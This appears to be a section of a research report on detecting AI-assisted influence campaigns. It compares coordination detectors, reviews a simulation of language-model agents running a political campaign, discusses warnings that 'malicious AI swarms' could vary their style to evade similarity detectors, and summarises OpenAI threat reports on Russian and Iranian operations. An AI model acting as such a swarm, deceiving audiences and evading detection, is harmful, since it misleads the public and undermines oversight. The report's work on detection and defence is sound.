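Ariyarathne and colleagues compared their method with three that look for accounts doing the same thing. The table gives the F1 scores.

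| Data | Behaviour change | Same retweets | Same hashtags | Same posting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 32 state operations (mean) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

On fox8, two older methods outperformed the new one. ChatGPT had varied the accounts' wording, but they still retweeted the same posts and were active at the same times. However, the human accounts' tweets dated from years before ChatGPT, which made the test easier because any method that uses posting times could separate the two groups by date alone.

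On the state operations, the new method did best in 24 of 32 cases. It separated the accounts perfectly in one Chinese and one Venezuelan operation. It did worst on the operations labelled Qatar (0.71), Iran 5, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and Russia 1 (0.74 each), where it classified roughly seven accounts in ten correctly, compared with five for guessing. Matching posting times worked better on all of these except Russia 1, and matching retweets was almost perfect for operations in Spain and Uganda. Ariyarathne and colleagues note that accounts run by real people are especially hard to detect.

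The test favoured the new method in several ways. The method judged each account by comparing it with the other accounts of the same campaign, whose labels it already had. An investigator facing an unknown campaign has no such labels, and the patterns differed between campaigns. Each test also had as many control accounts as campaign accounts, so precision would be far lower on a real platform, where campaign accounts are much rarer. The controls had short histories, which may have made them easier to recognise. The rival methods were also weak. Two of the three averaged below 0.67, the score a detector would get by flagging every account in such a balanced set.

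These operations also predate ChatGPT. Fox8 is the only part of the coordination test with accounts that used a modern language model, and its operators seem to have used the model only to write text.

### Agents that coordinate without a script

A language model can also decide what an account does. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a simulated social network of 50 accounts, each controlled by a language model that chose whether to post, comment, repost or follow. Ten were campaign agents, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

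The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the campaign agents shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met privately every five rounds, reviewed their results and each proposed three tactics, and a separate agent then ranked the five best. No person chose any agent's actions. The researchers ran each arrangement three times, for 50 rounds each time.

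From the first arrangement to the third, the agents' network became denser, their posts more alike and their reposts more synchronised, and the hashtag spread earlier. Knowing who their teammates were had nearly as much effect on the agents' coordination as meeting and voting. The researchers measured reposts with the kind of similarity score used on real campaigns, so existing methods already look for the pattern the agents produced.

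The simulation is weaker evidence of how such a campaign would affect people, because the audience consisted of language models too. One account in five belonged to the campaign, far more than on any real platform. Every campaign agent was also instructed to spread the same hashtag, so some similarity was certain. The agents had no reason to hide that they were working together.

Still, the experiment separates unscripted coordination from spontaneity, which researchers have often treated as the same thing. If nobody had told a group of human accounts what to post, that was evidence of a spontaneous crowd. Ten agents with a common goal can also act together without a script, so "self-organised" no longer implies that people did the organising. The agents are neither spontaneous nor organic, because no real person is speaking through them as themselves, and whoever wrote the goal organised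 the campaign, even if that person never saw a post.

The opposite case, in which real supporters post through software, is harder. Suppose 1,000 people support a petition, and each asks an AI assistant to write and post a comment in their name. The comments may resemble each other because many people use the same assistant, and a detector might flag the group. But the supporters are real and may never have heard of each other. A shared assistant can make their behaviour similar without coordination, as a shared news feed can. The accounts are partly automated and the support is organic, so neither label can replace the other. An investigator still has to ask who is speaking, who set the goal and whether anyone has hidden it.

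### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha, Menczer and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that such agents could fundamentally change influence campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

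Schroeder and colleagues expect agents that differ from one another in style and rhythm to evade detectors that look for similarity. They also accept that swarms of agents would be hard to distinguish from grassroots movements, which often come in bursts. They recommend that platforms continuously monitor traffic for unusual coordination, with outside audits. They expect this to make manipulation more expensive, but not to stop it.

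A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), stresses that a swarm needs agents that adapt and organise themselves collectively, not just a large amount of AI-written political content. In the most advanced type, the agents would also revise their own intermediate goals. Fox8 falls well short of this. Yang and Menczer suspected that one fixed set of probabilities determined what its accounts did.

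Sceptics can reply that most operations were not held back by a shortage of text. The Internet Research Agency had plenty of writers, yet Eady and colleagues found that its tweets mostly reached a small group of users and had no measurable effect on opinions. Better writing does little for an account with no followers. Schroeder and colleagues cite the same study but attribute the operation's limits partly to human labour, which is costly and slow to adjust. They argue that agents could test many versions of a message and keep those that work.

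The disagreement is largely about whether agents could use that feedback to win an audience. Schroeder and colleagues point out that language models have changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments. But the participants had agreed to read the text, and most campaigns fail to get people to read theirs. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) likewise separates production from persuasion, arguing that AI can increase the amount and quality of propaganda but that its effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

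Some coordinated accounts are well placed to reach other users. Di Marco and colleagues simulated how messages would spread through real retweet networks if they started from the accounts of known state operations, from the same number of randomly chosen accounts, or from the same number of accounts at the core of the network. In the simulation, messages from several operations spread at least as far as those from the core accounts. However, coordinated accounts in the 2019 British election had little influence on how actual tweets spread. The simulation gave every user the same chance of passing on a message, so it measures how well placed the accounts were, not whether anyone believed them.

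### What an AI company can see

When operators use a commercial chatbot, its provider has a record of their requests that neither platforms nor academics can see. The record may include drafts, instructions and staff reports to managers. DiResta notes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to draft their campaign doctrine. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed their security practices.

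OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that hid behind invented institutions and journalists. The first, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, came from Russia and used a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose public leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used* (2026), the centre presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora. Its local employees, apparently unaware that they worked for Russians, did the research in good faith and produced much of what the centre published.

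No test of the accounts could have exposed those employees, because they were real people doing real work. The evidence came from the operators' reports to their superiors. These reports covered wages, hiring and dismissals, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russian group probably ran the centre (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*). The operators also asked about Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's organisation, far more than about any other Russian body. OpenAI did not name a government agency. Some of the campaigns the reports exposed had not previously been attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

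In the Iranian operation, the operators placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026 under the names of seven invented journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve articles, write pitches to editors and generate batches of comments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that part of the evidence came from Instagram, whose public information gave Iran as the location of one "American freelance writer" account. OpenAI thought the operation resembled a commercial firm working for a client, but did not identify it.

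OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, an operation rated 1 stays within one community on one platform, while one rated 6 leads to a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five operations in that earlier OpenAI report scored above 2. The Russian campaign of August 2026, with its "Svetofor coalition", reached the lower end of 3. OpenAI gave the Iranian operation of October a 4 and Dark Clark a 5.

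Dark Clark received its score partly because officials felt they had to answer its fakes. During protests in Bolivia in May, for example, the group released a forged recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government issued a denial. The Iranian articles ran in outlets with established audiences, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, while the operation's AI-written comments attracted few likes or replies.

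These ratings give some support to the sceptics. The two campaigns reached further than most by using real employees, real publications and a real political crisis, and OpenAI wrote that they closely resembled complex operations from before AI. People directed both, so neither was a swarm. But the scale measures how far a campaign spread and how institutions reacted, so a high score is not evidence that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI also assigned the scores itself.

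An AI company also sees only the operators who use its own products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI is one company among many. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation exposed by Anthropic that belonged to the same actor as one OpenAI had banned the year before. Neither company knew the full extent of the activity until Anthropic published its findings. No provider has a record of requests to an open model that operators run on their own computers. The cases that companies publish therefore come from operators who trusted a commercial chatbot with their internal paperwork, and these operators may be less careful than the rest.
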